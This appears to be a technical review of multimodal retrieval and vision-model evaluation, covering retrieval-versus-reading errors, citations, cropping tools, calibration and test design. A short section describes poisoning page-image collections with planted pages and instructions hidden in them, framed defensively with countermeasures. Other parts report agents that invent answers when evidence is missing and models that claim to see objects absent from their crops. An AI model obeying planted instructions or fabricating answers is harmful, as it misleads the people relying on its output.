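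Search was a much smaller problem when one page was enough to answer the question. In *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Double-Bench, with 5,168 questions about 72,880 pages in six languages. On one-step questions, a simple pipeline that paired the ColQwen retriever with GPT-4o had the right page in its top five 89.5% of the time, and it answered correctly about as often as GPT-4o did when given the parsed contents of the right pages. On two-step questions, retrieval success fell to 69.3% and answer accuracy to 46.2%.

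Shen and colleagues also see search as the main bottleneck, but one of their comparisons shows how much the reading stage matters. The ColQwen pipeline found the evidence for 79.5% of all questions and answered 60.4% correctly. MDocAgent, in which several AI agents examine the text and images, found the evidence for only 68.8% but answered 64.5% correctly. The choice of reader also had a large effect. When given the right pages for one-step questions, Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 87.4% correctly and GPT-4o answered 67.8%, although Qwen had an advantage because the researchers had used it to identify those pages.

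When a study reports only recall and final accuracy, the formula still shows that a can be at most accuracy divided by R, because b can't be negative. *UniDoc* (2025) describes a system that selects pages before answering, and counts a search as successful only if it finds every page needed.

| Test | All pages found | Answers correct | Highest possible a |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 72.3% | 52.5% | 73% |
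| SlideVQA (slide decks) | 80.6% | 65.1% | 81% |
| DUDE (varied documents) | 83.6% | 47.8% | 57% |

On DUDE, the system had every page it needed for more than four fifths of the questions but answered fewer than half correctly, so reading was a larger problem than retrieval.

Whether retrieving more items helps also depends on the material. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested only text, using 50 questions that each needed several passages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 38% correctly with four passages, 58% with 50 and 70% with 200. Unlike in the invented example above, the gain in recall outweighed any loss in reading accuracy. With so few questions, the sampling error is about seven points, but the trend is too large to be chance. A test with 200 page images would be much harder.

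### Page images or extracted text?

A retrieve-then-read pipeline can search page images or the text extracted from them, and it can pass either one to the model that answers the question. The format that works best for search may not work best for answering.

Loison and colleagues tested search on 26,000 pages in English and French. Jina-v4, which accepts both images and text, scored 57.6 on nDCG@10 with page images and 50.4 with extracted text. Reranking put text ahead. A text reranker raised the text score by 13.2 points, to about 63.6, while an image reranker added only 0.2 points on average and made the results worse in four of the ten collections. The rerankers dated from 2025, and the gain from reranking depends heavily on the model, as it does when ranking whole lists.

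Retrieval quality also varies by language. In Double-Bench, ColQwen, which searches page images, found the evidence for 86.0% of English questions but only 42.7% of Arabic ones. A text embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, found it for 68.5% of the Arabic questions.

The evidence favours giving the reader model both text and images. *UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs on 1,600 questions about 70,000 PDF pages, measuring how completely each answer covered the necessary facts. A pipeline that searched text and images separately and gave the reader both scored 68.4%, compared with 65.3% for text alone, 64.1% for a single embedding model covering both, and 54.5% for page images alone. In commerce and manufacturing, page-image search found 84.3% of the evidence and text search found 82.9%, which means that much of the loss from using page images alone there must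 come from reading. Combining five results from each search raised the share of evidence found to 91.4%.

Loison and colleagues were more favourable to images, reporting that either page images alone or a mixture with text improved the answers. The two studies used different documents and pipelines, so they don't settle whether images alone are enough. Both found that a mixture works well, and the engineer's question shows why, since the 2019 figure is in a chart and the 2018 figure is in a table that software can usually extract as text.

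The price of processing images also depends on the reader model. In *Controlled Evaluation*, the same text and images used 861 input tokens on Meta's Llama 4 models and 9,477 on GPT-4o mini. On questions that could be answered only from the images, GPT-4o mini cost 17 times as much per question as Llama 4 Scout and did no better (8.6% for GPT-4o mini, 11.4% for Scout).

### Evidence that the reader ignores or can't use

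Even when a page reaches the reader, the reader may miss it among the other pages or answer from its training instead. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave four open models only the pages with the evidence instead of a whole document, and their average answer scores rose by 2 to 5 points out of 100. When the models were given several documents, only one of them relevant, removing the others raised the scores by 5 to 13 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained the most.

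An item can also be relevant without being useful. A photograph of the Harbour Road station matches the engineer's question well but contains no electricity figure. *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes ranking images by how much they help the reader answer instead of by similarity. On one test this raised scores by up to 16 points. In some cases, the chosen images worked slightly better than those people had marked as correct. Several ordinary pipelines did worse than the same reader did without any search.

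### When text and image disagree

A pipeline that sends both extracted text and page images can give the reader two versions of one number. If the extraction software misreads 1,840 as 1,340, the reader receives 1,340 as clean text and 1,840 as a few visual tokens. Two reports can also give different figures without any extraction error, for example if the company corrected its 2018 figure a year later.

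Little is known about which source a model will follow when the retrieved sources contradict each other. UniDoc-Bench, Double-Bench and CrossModalQA sort their questions by the kind of evidence or the number of steps, and none has a category for such conflicts. Models are known to favor familiar answers over visible ones, so they may pass over an unusual but correct number in a chart for a more ordinary one in the text. The error budget doesn't capture this problem, because it counts the evidence as present whenever the right page is among the results, even if they also contain a wrong number.

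### Answering when the search found nothing

In the invented starting point, 15% of searches fail and the reader gets 90% of those questions wrong, which is 13.5% of all questions. The formula treats all of these failures alike, but "I could not find the 2018 figure" is much better for the engineer than a false number. If the reader admitted failure in four out of five of these cases, failed searches would lead to false answers on only 2.7% of all questions.

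Shen and colleagues found that the pipelines of 2025 differed greatly in how they responded when the search missed the evidence. M3DocRAG, a simple pipeline, usually declined to answer. MDocAgent and ViDoRAG, which use several agents, attempted nearly every question and often invented an answer when the evidence was missing. Yet M3DocRAG ranked last on accuracy, with 45.1% of its answers correct, partly because its search was weaker and probably also because the scoring gives no credit for declining. Developers who choose a pipeline by accuracy alone may end up with one that guesses.

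Newer models seem much better at recognising missing evidence. In *GEMS-RAG* (2026), a test on engineering standards, Claude Fable 5 received full credit on 29 of 30 questions whose answers were not in the documents. The sample is small, so the true failure rate could be above 10%. The test doesn't cover the harder case in which the answer exists but the search missed it. The reader then receives pages that look right, such as the Harbour Road table for 2017, and has to notice that the year is wrong.

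### Right answer, wrong page

Ma and colleagues tested citations separately from search by giving 20 models complete PDFs averaging about 41 pages. Each model had to answer a question and give the page and coordinates of the paragraph, table or figure that supported its answer. The strict score counts a question only if the answer is right and the citation either supports it or covers most of the essential evidence.

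| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Answer and citation both right | Essential pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% | 57.8% |

The first three models answered about equally well but differed greatly in their citations. Slightly misplaced boxes caused only 1% to 5% of the failures on the strict score. Citations of the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%, and wrong answers caused most of the rest.

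In one example, GPT-5.4 was asked for the hourly rates in a contract's optional extra years. It gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, but cited a different price table that showed $145. Anyone who checked the citation would have thought the answer was wrong.

Image size affects citations more than answers. When the researchers cut images to a quarter of their pixels, Qwen3-VL-235B's average answer score fell from 72.3 to 53.5, while its strict score fell from 22.5% to 5.3%. Most open models in the comparison received smaller images than GPT-5.4, so they probably look weaker in the table than they are.

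Part of the problem is the required citation format. Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, had six open models quote their evidence instead of giving coordinates. Software then divided the pages into blocks and used an embedding model to find the block each quotation came from. The share of correct answers with bad citations fell from between 82% and 97% with coordinates to between 39% and 65% with quotations, and the answers stayed about as good.

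Evidently, the models could often identify the passage they were using but couldn't give its position as numbers. Even so, at least two in five correct answers had a bad citation. Liu and colleagues reduced this share to 28.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B by training it with a reward that required both a correct answer and relevant evidence.

Citing every necessary passage is harder still. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, only 8% to 28% of responses, depending on the model, gave the right answer and correctly cited every necessary passage, even though the request always included those passages. Fable 5 scored much higher on citations for the engineering standards, between 92% and 97% depending on the type of evidence, but the two tests grade citations differently.

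People also disagree about where evidence begins and ends. When Loison and colleagues had several annotators draw boxes around the evidence on the same page, the area that two annotators both marked was on average only half of the area that either marked. A model therefore can't be expected to match one person's box exactly, but it should still cite the right page.

### When a near miss is good enough

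Search helps most reliably when the reader can use a result that isn't an exact match. For example, a model reproducing a chart can use a script for a similar chart to see how to place the legend and label the axes, even without the script that drew the original.

Geng and colleagues used their search model, CodeMMR, to find example code for several small VLMs that had to write code reproducing a picture. On ChartMimic, a test of chart reproduction, the examples raised the share of scripts that ran without an error by 10.0 points on average. Examples from GME, a general embedding model, produced gains four to five points smaller. On the web pages of WebCode2M, visual accuracy rose by 9.4 points. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it rose from 38.5% to 47.2%.

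The gains on charts were largest for text and layout. Qwen2-VL-7B's score for the text in a chart rose from 26.4% to 34.1%, but its score for colours rose only from 23.3% to 26.7%. The researchers checked 200 of its charts by hand and found fewer missing axis titles, wrong legend names and misplaced legends. A similar script would help with these errors, while the colours depend on the picture being copied.

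The readers were open models from 2023 and 2024 that were weak without help. A late-2026 model that already writes working chart code has less to gain from general examples, but it might still benefit from a company's own scripts, which show house styles and private software libraries it never saw in training.

### Planted and misleading pages

Someone can add pages to a shared collection to change the answers. *Scaling Beyond Context* (2025), a survey of systems that search documents, lists research in which a single image poisoned a search of page images. Misleading pages, such as a draft report with the wrong totals or a mock-up with invented data, can also get in by accident.

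Planted pages cause errors that the budget doesn't show. The search works, the reader reads the page correctly, and the citation points to the right place, but the source is false. A more faithful reader doesn't help, because it repeats the false figure more accurately. Text on a planted page might also influence the reader directly, just as a false note about earlier reviews changed models' ratings of edited photographs.

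Much less is known about defences. A company can limit who may add files, record where each page came from, and treat any instructions inside a retrieved page as content, not commands. It can also require two sources for important figures, which helps only if different people supplied them. It is still unclear how much these measures protect a collection of page images, and ordinary accuracy tests can't measure this unless they include planted pages.

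## How should the work be divided and the result checked?

A request should include only the images that a model must see side by side. It's better to collect facts about single images, such as how many tiles are cracked, in separate requests and use ordinary code to count, sort and do arithmetic on the answers. Tools that let a model crop, zoom and run code can more than double its score on exact measurement, but on other questions they often add cost for little gain. Developers need to test a system on their own labelled images. A score of 80% on 100 images is uncertain by about eight points either way.

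### Four ways to find the photograph with the most cracked tiles

Suppose a building inspector has 40 photographs of tiled walls, each 4000×3000 pixels, and wants the one that shows the most cracked tiles. Software shrinks each to 2000×1500 pixels, which takes 3,888 visual tokens on Claude Opus 5.5. The inspector could divide the work in four ways:

1. All 40 photographs go into one request, and the model names the one with the most cracked tiles.
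2. Each photograph gets its own request. The model counts the cracked tiles, and code picks the highest count.
3. The model first counts on small copies of 1000×750 pixels (972 tokens each). Code keeps the top five, cuts their originals into quarters at full detail, and adds up new counts for the quarters.
4. Each photograph gets its own conversation with a cropping tool, and the model looks at four full-detail crops before it answers.

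The likely error of each design depends on how far off the counts are. The typical errors below are invented to show the arithmetic. In this example, one photograph has 14 cracked tiles, three have 11 and the other 36 have five each, and errors are assumed to follow a bell curve whose standard deviation is the typical error.

| Design | Requests | Visual tokens | Cost | Typical error of a count | Chance of picking the right photograph |
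|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All in one request | 1 | 155,520 | $0.62 | 4 tiles | 39% |
| 2. One request per photograph | 40 | 155,520 | $0.62 | 2 tiles | 70% |
| 3. Small copies, then five in quarters | 60 | 116,640 | $0.47 | 3 tiles, then 1 | 89% |
| 4. Model crops every photograph | 200 | 2,332,800 | $9.33 | 1 tile | 96% |

The first two designs cost the same, but putting several images in one request probably makes the counts worse. GPT-5's counting accuracy fell by 19 points when a request held eight images, and models in the same study did better with a separate question for each image.

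The third design is the cheapest because it examines only the five finalists in full detail. Its main risk is that the first pass leaves out the right photograph, which no later step can recover. With a typical error of three tiles on the small copies, this happens about 7% of the time. Keeping ten finalists instead of five would add about 31 cents.

The fourth design is expensive because the API receives the whole conversation again at every turn. The first request for a photograph contains one image and the fifth contains five, so the API receives 15 images per photograph. Prompt caching, a discount on repeated input, would reduce the bill. But cracks can be anywhere on a wall, so the model has to check all of it and doesn't need to choose where to look. Code can cut every photograph into quarters in advance and send each quarter once, which takes 160 requests and 622,080 tokens and costs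 $2.49. This saves money without making the result worse if the counts are as accurate. A tile on a cut would appear in two quarters, so the quarters should overlap slightly, and the model should count a tile only where its centre is visible.

The calculation also assumes that errors are random. A model that misses a fifth of the cracks in every photograph would still pick the worst wall, but one that misses cracks only in shaded photographs could fail every time that wall is in shade, and repeating the request wouldn't help.

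### Collecting facts first and comparing them in code

In the second design, a list of tiles is better than a total. The model can go through the visible tiles row by row and mark each as cracked, sound or unclear, and code can count the marks. An inspector who doubts a count can check the marks against the photograph. Whoever writes the instructions for the list also has to settle questions that are easy to miss when asking only for a total, such as whether a chipped corner counts as a crack. A photograph taken from farther back may have the highest count only because it shows more tiles, so the inspector may prefer the share of tiles that are cracked, which code can calculate from the same list.

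Current models are much better at reasoning from facts than at getting the facts out of a picture. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested models on rendered scenes of four to eight simple objects, asking whether statements about them were true, such as that a cube would fit through the gap between two other objects. For half the statements, the flat picture suggests the wrong answer, for example because a nearby cube covers more pixels than a distant gap. Claude Opus 5.5, at low reasoning effort, was right on 85.7% of 600 statements, but its accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when the picture suggested the right answer than when it didn't. When the prompt gave the objects' positions on the ground as text, with a definition of each relation, Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all scored between 99% and 100%.

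A zoom tool and a Python interpreter reduced Opus 5.5's 21-point gap by only 5.3 points, although the model could draw boxes around objects almost perfectly when that was its only task. Part of the reason is that pixel measurements aren't always enough to tell whether an object fits through a gap. A simple program given exact pixel measurements was right on 65% of the statements about fitting through gaps, and on 97% when it was also given each object's distance from the camera. An inspector who asks whether a pallet will fit between two columns therefore needs to supply a measured distance, because better cropping can't recover it.

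Questions that compare two photographs, such as whether a crack has grown since last year, still need both in one request. Code can pair the photographs in advance.

### What cropping, zooming and running code add

Tools help most on tasks that need exact measurement. On the charts in Chartography, Anthropic found that tools raised Claude Opus 5's score from 29.6% to 83.0% and Claude Fable 5's from 36.6% to 84.2%. The newer Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% with tools. The three models' scores spanned 13 points without tools and about three points with them, so tools mattered far more than the choice of model on this test.

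A model's score without tools is also a poor predictor of its score with them. On the machine parts of BenchCAD, Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5 without tools (0.366 against 0.376) but far above it with tools (0.821 against 0.675). On the dense documents of GDP.pdf, Fable 5 gained 4.4 points with tools and Opus 5 gained 2.1, while Fable 5.1 gained nothing.

Google reports smaller gains across a wider range of tests, with Gemini 3 Flash improving by 5% to 10% on most vision tests when it can write and run Python (Doshi, 2026, *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*). In one example, the model counts the fingers on a hand by drawing a numbered box on each. The same method suits counting cracked tiles, and an inspector can check the count against the marked-up picture. Gemini 3 Flash decided by itself when to zoom, but it had to be told explicitly to rotate an image or do calculations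 on it.

Tools can also make a model worse. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested two open models on six sets of questions about small details in large pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's developers had trained it to use a crop-and-zoom tool, and access to one raised its average score from 53.0% to 61.2%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no such training, and access to the tool lowered its average score from 48.4% to 42.2%. Most of that loss appeared even when the researchers described the tool in the prompt but blocked its use.

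Their analysis separates the questions a tool fixes from those it breaks. In simplified form,

change in accuracy = (1 − A)·f − A·h

where A is the accuracy without the tool, f is the share of wrong answers that the tool corrects, and h is the share of right answers that it spoils. If f is 30% and h is 5%, a model with 80% accuracy gains two points and a model with 95% accuracy loses about three. A developer should therefore offer tools for the questions a model usually gets wrong and leave them out for the easy ones.

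Further training on these tasks taught the models little about using the cropping tool. More than 70% of the change in accuracy during training also appeared when the models answered without it. The researchers then examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong with the tool available. In a sample of 100 where it hadn't cropped the image, it should have done so in 82. In the 99 where it had cropped, it chose the wrong place in 52 and answered wrongly despite a correct crop in another 37.

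Some models barely use the crops they make. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models trained to zoom: DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV. All three called tools on more than 94% of questions but gained at most 3.0 points, so there were more than 30 questions with tool calls for each extra right answer. The researchers then replaced the model's first crop with one that didn't contain the relevant object. DeepEyes still reported seeing the object in 98.8% of cases. CodeV made the opposite error and reported not seeing the object in 87.9% of crops that did contain it.

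Zhao and colleagues suspect that the cause is training on questions a model can answer without zooming, because the model is then rewarded whether or not it looks at the crop. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions where the right crop improved its answers. It correctly reported whether the object was in the crop 94.5% of the time, and its accuracy on the detail test V\* rose from 78.5% to 90.1%. The result supports their explanation, although they also used new training images and an extra reward for answering without tools when possible.

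Giving a model more kinds of tools doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) reports the effect of adding pointing, rotating, measuring and search to a zoom tool for medical images. On unfamiliar data, the full set lowered a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.1 points and raised an eight-billion-parameter model's by 0.5. Each extra call can also introduce errors, because the model may write faulty code or misread the result. *ToolVision* (2026) therefore rewards a model for using a tool only on questions where tools clearly beat its unaided answer.

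Even the strongest agents can miss thin defects, so they may miss cracks. In *MarrBench* (2026), a test of classic computer vision tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked a large fault on a circuit board but missed a thin one, while Gemini 4 Argon found both. All ten models scored lower on real photographs than on computer-generated images. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of them, averaged 40.8 out of 100 on 14 tasks with real photographs and 73.8 on 40 tasks with generated images. The tasks also differed, so the type of image may not explain the whole gap. Still, a system that works on clean renderings needs testing on site photographs.

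Developers who offer tools should limit the number of calls. The system in *ZoomLynx* (2026) allows three, and failed calls count towards the limit. In 2% to 9% of answers that used at least two calls, depending on the model, the last call repeated an earlier crop or added nothing.

### When a model should not answer

A model can usually give a confidence score, but the score may have little to do with the image. *VL-Calibration* (2026) describes training a model to give separate scores for what it saw (v) and for its reasoning (r). Software combines them with the harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r), which is closer to the lower score than a plain average would be. If the model is 30% sure that it read the photograph correctly and 90% sure of its reasoning, the result is 45% instead of 60%.

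*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) casts doubt on what the separate scores measure, though they are a sensible idea. Its experiments changed parts of the text a model had written before giving its confidence, including its description of the image. The model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70% to 79% for a model trained with the VL-Calibration method. Such a score may still be useful as a sign of how difficult a photograph looks, but it is unlikely to reveal that the model has misread that photograph.

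Comparing the answers from repeated runs reveals random errors but not those the model makes every time, such as errors from position bias. DeepEyes would probably report that the missing object is present in five runs out of five. Changing an irrelevant detail in each run, such as the position of the crops, is a more informative check, but accepting only answers that stay the same also rejects some correct ones.

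To use confidence at all, a developer has to compare it with results. Suppose a model judges whether each of 200 tiles is cracked and gives one of three confidence levels. These figures are invented:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% |

The expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and measured accuracy weighted by the number of answers, is eight points. The model is overconfident, but its scores put the answers in the right order, so the inspector can check the least confident ones first.

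Whether an answer needs checking depends on how much a mistake costs. If having a person check an answer costs $1 and a wrong answer costs $10, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 10%. In this example, even answers with 95% stated confidence are wrong 16% of the time, so a person should check all 200.

A model should also be able to decline to answer and say why. ZoomLynx lets its model give a reason such as insufficient evidence, an absent target or an ambiguous question. The reason determines what to do next. Someone has to revisit the site if the photograph is blurred, but not if the question was about tiles and the wall has none.

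### Testing a system on one's own images

A test should use a random sample of the images the system will receive, including the dark and crooked ones. Two people should label each image before they see any model's answer. If they disagree about what counts as a crack, the instructions to the model are probably unclear too. The developer should set part of the sample aside while adjusting the prompt and use it only once, at the end, because a prompt tuned on a set of images will score better on those images than on new ones.

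A few changes to the same labelled images reveal most of the weaknesses described in earlier sections:

| Change | Problem it reveals |
|---|---|
| Send the same photographs in several orders | The answer depends on position |
| Add 5 and then 20 photographs of untiled walls | Irrelevant images lower accuracy |
| Include sets in which no tile is cracked | The model names a photograph anyway |
| Blur the cracked tile | The model guesses what it can't see |
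| Replace a crop with one of sound tiles | The model ignores its own crops |

Blurring needs a control, because a model could learn to answer "can't tell" whenever it sees a blur. Zhao and colleagues made unanswerable questions for training by hiding the relevant part of an image, then made answerable ones by applying the same edit to an irrelevant part. In the inspector's test, each photograph with a blurred crack should be paired with one that has an equally large blur on a blank part of the wall. A good system declines to answer for the first photograph but answers for the second.

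The test items should also be balanced against shortcuts. If the photographs with the most cracks are usually also the darkest, a model could do well by picking dark photographs. Dan chose items so that the shortcut gave the right answer exactly half the time, then compared accuracy on the items where it was right with accuracy on those where it was wrong. The inspector could do the same with darkness, or with the number of tiles in view.

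Each stage also needs its own score, as in the error budget for search and reading. In the third design, the first pass keeps the right photograph 93% of the time and the second picks it from the finalists 96% of the time, for 89% overall. If the first pass scores low, the inspector should keep more finalists or use larger copies; if the second does, the close reading needs to improve. A system with tools needs separate scores for whether the model cropped when it should have, whether the crop contained the target, and whether the model read it correctly.

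### How many test images are enough?

If a system gets a share p of n independent test items right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a measured accuracy of 80%, that gives:

| Test items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±25 points |
| 50 | ±11 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 400 | ±4 points |
| 1,600 | ±2 points |

With 100 items, a system that scores 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 72% to 88%, and halving that margin takes four times as many items. Differences between two groups are even more uncertain. Dan's gap for each relation compares two groups of 60 items, and its margin is about ±15 points.

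The inspector has to be careful about what counts as an item when working out the margin of error. With 400 labelled photographs, the measured accuracy of individual judgements has a margin of about four points. But each test of finding the worst photograph needs a set of 40, so 400 photographs make only ten separate sets, and the margin is 25 points. Code can draw hundreds of different sets from the same 400 photographs, which helps in comparing designs, but those sets share photographs, so they aren't independent tests. Photographs of the same wall aren't independent either, so 400 photographs from ten buildings are a worse guide to accuracy on the next building than 400 from 100 buildings.

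Comparing two designs takes fewer photographs if both are tested on the same ones, because only the photographs on which they differ matter. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, only the second design is right on 20 and only the first is right on eight. If the designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the second is probably better. A 12-point difference would be less convincing if each design had been tested on a separate sample of 100.

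Detecting rare errors requires large tests. If a system correctly declines on all 100 sets without a cracked tile, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. When a full test is too expensive, a random sample of it can be used instead. Anthropic ran 1,000 of BenchCAD's 17,900 files and says scores on that subset have stayed within 0.01 of the full result.
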